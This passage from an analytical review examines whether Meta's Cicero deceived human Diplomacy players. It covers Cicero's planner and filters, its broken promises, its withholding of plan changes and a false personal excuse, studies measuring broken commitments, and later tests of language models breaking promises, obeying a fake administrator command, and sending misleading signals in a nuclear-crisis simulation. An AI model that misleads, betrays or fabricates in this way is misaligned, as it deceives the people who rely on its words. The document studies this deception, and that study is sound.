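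In a real game, each player's *Q* depends on what everyone else does, so piKL works in rounds, like the poker algorithm CFR. In each round, it computes every player's best policy against the others' average policies so far, then includes the result in the averages.

Jacob and colleagues tested different values of λ in games without messages. At λ = 0.1, the algorithm predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and its score was 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders more accurately than the same kind of search without an anchor. Staying somewhat close to human habits thus made the program stronger and more predictable to people.

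People also differ in how closely they follow habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from drawing λ at random in each round, as if each value were a type of player. Cicero does the same with six values from 0.001 to 0.3. A player with a high λ does roughly what the conversation suggests, while one with a low λ chooses whatever scores best. In the illustration, the predicted chance of an attack is 13% at λ = 0.3 and almost 100% at λ = 0.001. Averaged over the six values, it is 69%. So the more the other player would gain by breaking a promise, the less Cicero relies on it.

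Cicero also protects itself against liars this way. Bakhtin and colleagues state that it does not explicitly predict whether a message is deceptive. The complaint-based lie score served only to prepare training data.

Because conversations are private, Cicero makes a separate forecast for each opponent, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player. Its forecast of France's moves, for example, can't depend on what it told Austria. In each forecast, a faster model that ignores messages predicts the moves of the other five players. A network trained through self-play estimates the expected scores, with piKL-style planning used during training to keep the self-play agents close to human play. This network takes in the board and recent orders but no messages.

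### Choosing its own move

Cicero combines its forecasts of the other players and then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*u(a)* + λ · log *τ(a)*.

When a player chooses one action with certainty, the divergence equals −log *τ(a)*, so the trade-off is the same as before, although λ is now only 0.003.

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy instead of a person, with the same invented numbers. Keeping the promise is worth 0.5 + 0.003 × log 0.9 = 0.4997, and attacking is worth 0.6 + 0.003 × log 0.1 = 0.593, so Cicero attacks. With these anchor probabilities, it would keep the promise only if attacking added less than 0.0066 to its expected score, which is about one twentieth of the average score in a seven-player game (about 0.143). In actual games Cicero scaled λ with the uncertainty of the position and multiplied it by ten on the first turn, but even with a λ of 0.03 it would still attack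 here.

Brown and colleagues note that the small λ makes Cicero prefer moves consistent with its dialogue when several moves have similar values. When all moves have the same value, for instance because Cicero is certain to lose, the anchor policy determines its move. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, explained that Cicero may then retaliate against players who attacked it, because people do the same.

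λ is smaller here than in most of the forecasts so that Cicero can depart from the likely human move when that move is poor. The smaller λ also makes Cicero's actions less closely tied to its words. While planning, Cicero assumes that its opponents do not know which type of player it is and that it might well be one who keeps close to what it has said. But it then plays with a λ near the bottom of the range.

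### Choosing what to write about

Cicero uses the move it has just planned as its own half of the intent. For the recipient's half, it considers moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly bring up in this conversation. A move qualifies if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely move under both the piKL forecast and a model of human intents. Cicero then picks the qualifying move that gives it the highest expected score.

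In an example from Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, Cicero plays Austria and suggests that its ally Italy move an army from Venice to Piedmont. The move would help Italy hold off France, and it would also take the army away from Trieste, an Austrian supply centre it could otherwise have attacked. Cicero's message mentions neither reason, and Italy replies that it was planning the move anyway. A proposal that benefits Cicero can also benefit the recipient, but under the selection rule the recipient only has to be likely to make the move.

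Intents also include moves for later turns, up to the next turn on which units can move. To save time, Cicero takes these later moves from the model of human intents instead of planning them. In another of Meta's examples, Italy agrees in 1901 to attack Turkey and says it will need Austria's help in 1902. Cicero, playing Austria, answers, "Of course, happy to do that!" The planner had not selected moves to help Italy in 1902. At most, the dialogue model had a forecast of what a human playing Austria would say they intended to do.

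### Discarding messages

The dialogue model often writes things that are wrong or unwise, so every message has to pass several filters.

Sixteen classifiers check Cicero's draft messages for nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, such as messages with the wrong territory or number, or with text from a weaker model. Together, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages. In live games, they rejected 53% of the dialogue model's messages.

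A second filter checks whether a message fits Cicero's plan. It uses a model that predicts moves from conversations, and compares the probability of Cicero's planned move with and without the new message. If the message noticeably lowers that probability, Cicero discards it. For example, if Cicero plans to attack Vienna, a promise to leave Vienna alone should fail this test.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that the plan filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted Cicero's intent. Brown and colleagues report that this figure is based on only 20 such messages, among 1,013 from five games. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The researchers also used these messages to set the filter's threshold, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new messages.

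The third filter estimates how a message would affect Cicero's score. Cicero predicts how the recipient would move after reading each of eight candidate messages, then calculates what its own planned move would score against each predicted move. If the best and worst scores differ enough, it drops the bottom three messages and picks at random from the others. The researchers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages, they chose the accepted one in 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

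Simpler rules remove insults, repetition and about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", that tend to appear when the model invents details about a personal life.

### How a system that states its plans can mislead

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, as saying that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". MetaAI_Official gave the same account on Reddit. The planner can easily produce such changes. Suppose that Cicero is playing Italy and predicts that Austria's army will fall back to Vienna. An attack there would probably fail, so Cicero plans to support Austria at Munich and offers that support. After Austria accepts, Cicero plans again and predicts that the army will go to Munich, leaving Vienna empty. Attacking Vienna is now the better move, so Cicero has a reason to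 break an offer that matched its plan when it was sent.

Cicero might then say nothing about the change, because the separate model that decides whether to write to each player takes in the board and the conversation but not Cicero's current intents. The researchers added rules that make Cicero write to everyone early in the game, and later to players with whom it initially plans to cooperate. None of the rules they describe makes it withdraw a promise.

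Some promises may have been out of date when Cicero sent them. League players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so Cicero ran each of its six conversations on a separate machine and updated its orders on another. A message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to Austria. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages could therefore lag slightly behind Cicero's other conversations.

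Cicero could also mislead other players through the moves it proposed, without breaking a promise. Suppose it has decided to attack Vienna and is writing to Austria. Its rule for choosing the recipient's move favours the plausible Austrian move that lets Cicero gain the most from the attack, such as an advance on Munich. The dialogue model then receives both moves as the intent and may write that Munich looks weak. That message can be true and match the intent exactly, while still drawing Austria's army away from Vienna.

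The filters favour withholding in the same situation. Announcing the attack would lead Austria to defend Vienna, so the announcement scores badly on the value filter. A denial makes the attack seem less likely, so the plan filter should block it. Small talk and questions about Germany can pass both. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* attributes Cicero's withholding to its training. Training may have contributed, since people rarely announce their attacks and the dialogue model's training data had few such announcements. But after the model writes a message, the value filter removes it if it gives too much away.

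This filter matters for definitions of deception that depend on intention, because it selects messages by their predicted effect on the recipient's decision. When the attack succeeds because of Austria's false sense of security, the filter favours messages that preserve that sense. The selection is fairly weak, since the filter rejects the worst messages but does not pick out the most misleading one.

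### How much the conversation mattered

The researchers compared Cicero's orders in the league with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. Talking raised the number of support moves it successfully coordinated with other players from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players in the same games managed about 3.5. Jonathan May, who worked on a later study of Cicero, said that the agent "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying", according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He thinks its strength is knowing which moves to make.

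Simulated games also did not show that matching messages to plans helped Cicero win. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero took 32% of the score, while a version with no intents and no filters took 35.5%. The imitating programs responded mainly to how many messages they received, and the unfiltered version sent more. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without intents did about as well as its opponents. Brown and colleagues conclude that such games are a poor test of dialogue. The evidence that intents improved the messages therefore comes mostly from the expert ratings.

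Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how they would affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game. This is hard to reconcile with Meta AI's claim, in its announcement, that Cicero can work out that it will need a particular player later and devise a strategy to win that player's favour. Without such a model, the planner also did not account for the trust Cicero would lose by breaking a promise. The value network's inputs included recent orders, so its estimates could reflect an attack, but not whether the attack had broken a promise.

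The researchers considered letting the planner control the tone of messages as well as the moves they were about. They decided against it because intents that included tone would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose, and might have led the dialogue model into situations unlike its training data. Cicero's friendliness or coldness therefore came from the dialogue model's imitation of human players, and the planner never chose a tone to win someone over.

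## Whether Cicero deceived the people it played

Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so a game fitted into two hours. If nobody had won outright by the end of the game year 1908, the game stopped and the league divided the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player held. Bakhtin and colleagues report a mean score of 25.8% for Cicero and 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

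Cicero's opponents did not know which games included an AI. webDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research, but nobody told these players about Cicero until the study was over. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had tried to work out which power was the program so that they could attack it. In the league, no message during a game suggested that a player had noticed Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game. The researchers therefore caused the opponents' mistake about whom they were playing, and at least one of Cicero's messages reinforced it.

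The dispute about Cicero's honesty is mostly about its promises. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled its dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta's web page on the project has a section headed "Using honesty as a tactic", and Vice went further, reporting that the researchers had removed Cicero's ability to lie. Park and colleagues then read the game transcripts and concluded the opposite, calling Cicero "an expert liar". They describe a false alliance that they say Cicero planned in advance, agreements that it dropped, and a false statement about its private life.

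### The promise about the North Sea

In game 438141, Cicero played France. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea". After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany again, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

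The developers had answered such charges in general terms in December 2022, before Park and colleagues published theirs. Andrew Goff wrote on the team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero "only ever 'lied' by accident", because its messages matched its plans when it sent them and the plans changed later. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero allied with England only after it had arranged the attack with Germany.

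The order of the messages shows that Cicero had discussed an attack before it made the promise, but not that it still planned to attack when it made the promise. Cicero planned again after every message, and its plan contained only moves, with no record of an agreement with Germany to fool England. Cicero may have planned to support the North Sea when it wrote to England, then dropped that plan once England's acceptance changed Cicero's forecast of England's moves. The promise may also have been based on an outdated plan, since Cicero ran its conversations on separate machines. Or Cicero may never have planned the support. In that case, the dialogue model contradicted its instructions and the plan filter missed the contradiction, as it did with about a third of such contradictions in testing.

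We can't tell which of these explanations is right without knowing what moves Cicero had planned when it sent each message, and Park and colleagues quote only the messages. None of the three explanations fits their description of a fake alliance planned in advance, because the planner chose moves and could not choose what England should believe. The value filter came closest to making such a choice, by dropping messages that would have led the recipient to act against Cicero's interests.

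The last message is harder to defend. By then Cicero was urging Germany to attack England, citing England's trust as a reason the attack would work. The dialogue model could write this because it had access to Cicero's conversations with all six players and had learned from people who write such things to their allies. Even if Cicero meant the promise when it made it, the promise was now false, England still relied on it, and nothing in the published exchange corrects it. Under Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition, leaving England to believe the promise still held is deception. Park and colleagues' standard of an honest commitment also requires the player to keep the commitment.

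*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Cicero could technically have changed its mind between each of these messages, but rejects this as an absurd way to think about deception. It compares two people who each agree to share a flat with a friend and then get a job in another town. One tells the friend at once, and the other says nothing for weeks. Both changed their minds, but only the first was honest. Cicero resembled the second, since nothing in its design made it tell an ally that a promise no longer held.

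The essay also concludes from Cicero's success that its mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best for winning. That does not follow, because Cicero could have won through good moves despite a poor choice of messages. Later experiments suggest that its messages contributed little to its success.

### Agreements that Cicero dropped

Park and colleagues' second charge is betrayal. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia by attacking. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take the available gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria.

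These cases fit the developers' account better, because Cicero made the agreement before it formed the hostile plan. Its planner gave little weight to what Cicero had said earlier when another move would score clearly higher, so such reversals were predictable. But the developers' account covers only promises about the current turn. A troop-free zone or a non-aggression agreement is supposed to last many turns, and Cicero did not plan that far ahead. When it agreed not to attack Russia in future, it had no plan either way, so it is misleading to say that it "meant" the agreement.

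*We need to talk about Cicero* relays a related point from a forum commenter. When Cicero writes that it will keep Galicia free of troops, it may only be using the phrase that strong players tend to use in that position, without making a commitment. A human reader would still take the message as a commitment and might move an army away from the border.

Cicero's explanation to Russia also calls for caution. Its planner forecast other players' moves and may have predicted a Russian attack, but the dialogue model received the planned moves without the reasons for them. Brown and colleagues had noticed that this model was bad at explaining a complicated set of actions, and they trained some of the nonsense filters on invented justifications that began with words such as "because". The answer therefore imitated how people excuse a betrayal, though it might have been correct.

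### The phone call

The third charge concerns Cicero's explanation for a ten-minute absence, not its moves in the game. A fault in the researchers' computers had taken it offline. When it returned, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

A change of plan cannot explain this statement, because it was false from the start. Brown and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors with a list of blocked words, and attributed them to the training data, in which people often chat about their personal lives. The plan filter could not catch the error because it compared messages only with planned moves.

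Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human. That is plausible, because people in the earlier experiments had tried to find the program and attack it. But nothing indicates that Cicero chose the answer for this reason, and its planner did not represent whether others thought it was human. If deception is defined by intention, the message was an invented fact that happened to be useful. It still gave the player a false belief of a kind that people don't agree to when they join a game of Diplomacy.

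According to a later AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions, but called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products.

The transcripts show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. The frequency matters because Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires a regular pattern. They call Cicero's betrayal systematic, but they give examples rather than a count, and both the North Sea promise and the troop-free zone come from the same game.

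### Counting broken commitments

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured that rate in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. Unlike the league players, they knew they would face a program, though not which powers it controlled.

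Before each negotiation, players entered their planned moves. They then labelled every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. Cicero wrote 20,270 of the 27,665 messages in the games.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had been as strong as the people. Its advantage was greatest when playing Austria, with which it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. With Italy the two were almost level, at 4.1 and 3.9.

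To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. For example, the program extracts a support order from "I will support you into Sweden". A detector then compares the orders a player promised with those the player submitted, and counts any missing promised order as a broken commitment, whatever the reason. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a promise.

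The detector counts a suggested order as persuasion if the recipient had not planned it before the negotiation but then submitted it. The table gives the results for each combination of sender and recipient, and its last column shows how often attempts at persuasion succeeded.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
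| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The claim about deception depends heavily on counting per message. Cicero wrote about 205 messages per seat in each game, while people wrote about 107, and greetings and small talk lower the share of messages that contain a broken commitment. Counted per seat, the two were nearly equal, with Cicero breaking about 1.3 commitments per game and people about 1.4.

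The detector also makes many mistakes. Experts checked a sample of 4,792 messages and judged 28 to be lies. The detector had caught 20 of these and flagged 19 others, for a precision of 0.51 (the share of its flags that were correct) and a recall of 0.71 (the share of lies that it caught). If its error rates were the same for Cicero and for people, the corrected rates would be about 0.55% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.1% for people's messages to one another, so people would still break their word twice as often. But the error rates may have differed. The detector sometimes extracted orders that nobody had mentioned from short answers such as "Sure". It also had trouble with conditions. When Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if its unit was forced out of Serbia, the detector recorded a promise to move into Serbia. If people wrote such messages more often than Cicero did, some of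 the gap between them is measurement error.

The method also misses much of what Park and colleagues complained about. It works only with specific orders, so it can't detect a false offer of alliance, and it looks back no further than the previous message. In one game, a German player agreed at length with France to keep the border clear, then moved into the Ruhr, and the detector found nothing. It would also miss a story about a girlfriend. Even where the detector is right, it can't tell a promise that was false when made from one that the sender later abandoned. Wongkamjan and colleagues did log Cicero's initial planned moves, but they used them to measure persuasion. Comparing Cicero's promises with its plans when it sent them would directly test Goff's claim that Cicero meant what it wrote.

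The study therefore suggests that Cicero broke specific promises about moves no more often than people did, and probably less often per message. This is evidence against Cicero being an exceptionally treacherous player. It does not show that Cicero never misled anyone, since 53 of its messages to people were flagged, and about 27 broken promises would remain even if half of those were false alarms.

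### Suspicion and persuasion

People trusted Cicero less than they trusted one another. They labelled 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

These suspicions are poor evidence that Cicero lied. The human players sent one another 45 messages that they labelled as lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were among the 45. About 3% of the suspected messages were lies, compared with 2% of all messages, so the players did little better than chance. They may have distrusted Cicero because they knew that a program was present and could often recognise it. Their guesses about who was a program had an F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.58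 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. Even people who had never played Cicero before reached 0.77. In the league, where nobody expected a program, no opponent had exposed it.

People were also more willing to lie to Cicero than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to it (5.3%) as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent. They think the difference arose because players believed that Cicero does not hold grudges. Yet the same players broke specific commitments to Cicero slightly less often than commitments to people. Lies and broken commitments overlap only partly, because a lie can concern an alliance or a third player, and a player can break a promise that was sincere. In one exchange, a person playing France agreed to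 keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message as true, and then moved an army there.

The difference in persuasion is larger and better measured, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Part of this difference may again come from distrust of a known program, since a suggestion that would have worked in the 2022 league could have failed here because the recipient had guessed that Cicero sent it.

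### Whether talking won Cicero its games

If Cicero was not very persuasive, its messages can hardly explain its victories. When Meta presented the system, Jonathan Gratch, a researcher at the University of Southern California, called the work impressive but asked how much the dialogue contributed compared with the planning (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*). He noted that experts had rated about 10% of Cicero's messages as inconsistent with its plan or with the state of the game.

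Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. In 60 games, the three wrote freely. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games, matched only by the year and the powers involved.

The researchers then estimated how much each condition added to a player's supply centres. Messages about game actions did best, adding 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), but neither kind of meaningful message did significantly better than random ones. The country a copy played mattered more than the kind of messages it sent. Playing as France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times the estimate for messages about game actions.

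The interval still allows a moderate benefit. A gain of 0.9 centres would be considerable when an average player has about five. Copies of Cicero also respond to messages differently from people, and its developers had found that simulated games are a poor test of dialogue. These games therefore can't rule out that a well-timed message helped Cicero in the league. Park and colleagues assert that repeated deception helped it win game 438141, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They may be right, but they don't compare the result with how Cicero would have done if it had kept its promises, and a program that beats most people through its choice of moves would often have won anyway.

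### How people lie in Diplomacy

Any judgement of Cicero's honesty also depends on how honest human players are. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 messages from 12 games between people. Senders recorded whether each message was meant to be truthful, and recipients recorded whether they believed it. Senders labelled 842 messages, about 5%, as lies. By that standard, "largely honest" describes most human players too. But even a few lies can do serious damage, for example by persuading a neighbour to move troops out of their capital.

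Some of these lies are false claims to be honest. *PU-Lie* (2025), a later study of the same games, quotes an Italian player who wrote, "I believe every single message I've sent you all game has been truth", and labelled the message a lie. Peskov and colleagues also trained a model that predicted lies nearly as well as the human recipients did, although the recipients were poor at detecting them.

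*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later sorted the lies in the same data by keyword. Only 286 of the 842 lies contained words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy" that suggest a false statement about moves. The sorting is crude, but it implies that a detector limited to specific orders, like the one in the 2024 study, would miss most human lies.

The 2025 study tries to detect deceptive proposals by checking whether they are too good to be true. It uses Cicero's network for estimating expected scores to calculate three quantities, called bait, switch and edge. The earlier example, in which Italy promises to support Austria's attack on Munich but plans to take Vienna, can illustrate them with invented scores.

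- Bait is what the victim seems to gain by accepting, if the other player keeps the promise. Austria expects 0.20 if it attacks with Italian support and 0.14 if it stays at home while Italy makes its promised move, so the bait is 0.06.
- Switch is what the victim loses if the other player breaks the promise. Austria's score falls from 0.20 to 0.06 if it attacks and Italy enters Vienna, so the switch is 0.14.
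- Edge is what the deceiver gains because the victim accepted. Italy expects 0.22 from marching on Vienna if Austria's army has left and 0.13 if it has stayed, so the edge is 0.09.

A small neural network uses these three numbers and a representation of the message's wording to decide whether the message is a lie. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, it caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one other message, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, to judge each message directly, it caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. The model from 2020 had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.17.

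The 0.95 precision comes from only 20 flagged messages, and lies were more common in the test than in ordinary play, which makes high precision easier to reach. On Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes messages from people and Cicero, reviewers agreed with 73% of the method's flags. They compared each sender's promise with the sender's final orders, so this figure measures broken commitments, not lies. The method's main weakness is that it needs a concrete proposal. Of the 61 lies it missed in the first test, 41 contained no proposal about moves.

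When Cicero suggests a move to another player, it in effect picks the plausible suggestion with the largest edge. But if the message states Cicero's plan correctly, the promised move and the planned move are identical, and the switch is zero. A self-interested but truthful offer keeps a switch of zero unless Cicero changes its plan after sending it and the change hurts the recipient.

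## Language models in Diplomacy and bargaining

Cicero learned to talk from records of human games, and a separate planner chose its moves. General language models such as OpenAI's o3 have neither that training nor the planner. They can still play Diplomacy if a program describes the board in words, delivers their messages and turns their answers into orders. The program doesn't force models to act as they promised, and nothing forces them to when they bargain over goods either. So researchers can use both settings to measure how often models mislead others without being told to, and whether the models gain from it.

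### Playing Diplomacy from text

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets any chat model play the full game. Each turn, the program describes the position in text, listing each territory's owner, units and neighbouring regions, as well as the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres still to be won. For an Italian army in Venice, the text mentions the Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste. The program adds the orders from earlier turns, the model's current goals, and the model's rating of every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

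The model then negotiates by sending private messages to players it chooses or public messages to everyone. All players send their messages at the same time. After the last round of negotiation, the model writes a private diary entry that summarises what the players agreed, which moves it plans and whether it intends to keep its agreements. According to the instructions, it will not see the full negotiation again when it writes its orders, so the diary must include anything it will need from it. Finally, the model reads the diary, the position and a list of possible moves, reasons in writing and lists its orders. If an order is still invalid after a retry, the program makes the unit hold, meaning it stays where it is.

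The standard prompt instructs the model to win 18 supply centres, expand aggressively and avoid ordering units to hold. It includes no instruction for or against deception, although asking a model whether it intends to keep its agreements suggests that it might break them.

In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. Games ended no later than the in-game year 1925. The score was the number of years France survived plus its number of supply centres, with a bonus for an early win. o3 came first with 41.2 points, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Mistral-Small scored 31.1. Larger models generally did better, but the uncertainty ranges of many models ranked next to each other overlap.

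### Which promises the models kept

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability by tracking the promises that four models made in eight games each. GPT-4o sorted the promises in France's messages into four types: defensive promises, which are mostly non-aggression pacts; neutrality promises to stay out of a conflict; offensive promises to take part in a joint attack; and support promises to back another player's unit. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared each promise with the orders France gave immediately afterwards. It counted both attacks on the other player and failures to do what France had promised as betrayals.

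The table shows the share of promises of each type that the models broke.

| Model | Defensive | Neutrality | Offensive | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The average across all types ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how promises limit their freedom and break the ones that would limit it most.

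A simpler explanation is that the models were bad at giving orders. A unit that holds keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks any promise to attack or support. With an early version of the prompts, Mistral-Small gave hold orders 58.9% of the time. The game also rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid. Supporting another player's unit was especially difficult, because the list of possible moves included support only for the model's own units, and the model had to work out any other support orders itself. A model could therefore sincerely promise support and then fail to write the order.

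The defensive and neutrality promises are better evidence, since breaking one usually takes an attack. The models differed a lot in how often they broke these promises. Kimi-K2 broke almost half of its defensive promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash fewer than a fifth, although their rates for offensive promises were nearly the same. But each model played only eight games, and the judging is rough. When three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings judged the same 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is about halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement. This shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent with itself, but not that people would agree with it.

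In one game, Kimi-K2 as France threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied, and France moved an army into Tuscany as part of the settlement. A year and a half later in game time, France invaded anyway. In its diary, it noted that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy and could take Rome. This 1908 entry shows that Kimi-K2 attacked knowingly, but not that it already planned to in 1906. The entries written right after each negotiation would be more informative, because in them the model had to state whether it meant to keep its word. The published betrayal rates come from comparing promises only with orders, so they include changed plans and mistakes as well as lies.

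The rates of broken promises reported by Duffy and colleagues are not comparable with the finding that 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people contained a broken commitment. That figure divides broken promises by all messages, including small talk, whereas Duffy and colleagues divide them by promises. If Cicero's 6,960 messages to people contained 500 promises, the 53 broken ones would be 11% of them. If the messages contained 100 promises, the rate would be 53%. The methods also differ in what they count as a promise, since Cicero's detector searched for specific orders, while GPT-4o classified vague proposals beginning with "Let's" or "We should" as promises.

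Keeping agreements may have put o3 at a disadvantage. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but by only an insignificant 0.65 with them. They suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. But o3 was not among the four models whose promises they tracked, so they have no direct evidence that it was more reliable.

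A separate experiment tested lying on instruction. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to win over six players, all played by Mistral-Small, who regarded Turkey as an enemy. Its prompt told it which method of persuasion to use. An attempt succeeded if a player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and both lies and sincere apologies did clearly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. These figures measure how easily one small model changes its rating of another player, not whether it believed a particular lie or would have moved an army because of it.

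### Public signals and private actions in a nuclear crisis

A broken promise in Diplomacy may have been sincere when the player made it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) largely removes this ambiguity by having models choose their public signal and their action in the same step. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and finally chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously.

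The models chose from 30 options, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for his analysis, with 1,000 for all-out war, but the models did not see the numbers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time overall, with rates of 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once the conflict became nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Payne calls this pattern deliberate trust-building. He also quotes written reasoning about misleading an opponent, such as "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit."

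A model picks its signal and its action in the same step, so a mismatch between them is better evidence of an intention to mislead than a broken promise in Diplomacy is. However, the simulation requires separate entries for the two, which probably encourages mismatches. Each turn also carried a small chance that an "accident" would replace the chosen action with a more aggressive one. If the match rates use the actions carried out rather than those chosen, some of the mismatches are accidents.

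For much of one game, GPT-5.2 announced more extreme actions than it took. On turn 18, for example, it signalled an action at level 350 and took one at 80. On turn 19 it signalled a nuclear campaign at level 725 and chose exactly that, but its earlier bluffs had led Gemini to doubt it, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack. The accident rule then raised the campaign to level 1,000, which meant all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through, but the reasoning that Payne quotes for the final turn describes a limited strike on military targets and does not mention taking advantage of Gemini's doubts.

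Misleading signals did not clearly help models win. Gemini's signals matched its actions least often, and it won 4 of its 12 games against the other models. Claude and GPT-5.2, whose match rates were similar, won 8 and 6. Deadlines mattered more to the results. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

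In one developer's unreviewed test, four models played 162 games of So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950 so that nobody can win without betraying an ally. According to the project's website, also called So Long Sucker, Gemini invented institutions to manipulate the other models, and people who later played against the models won 88.4% of their games. People may have been better at the game, so their wins do not show that they saw through the models' lies.

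### Feigned interest in worthless items

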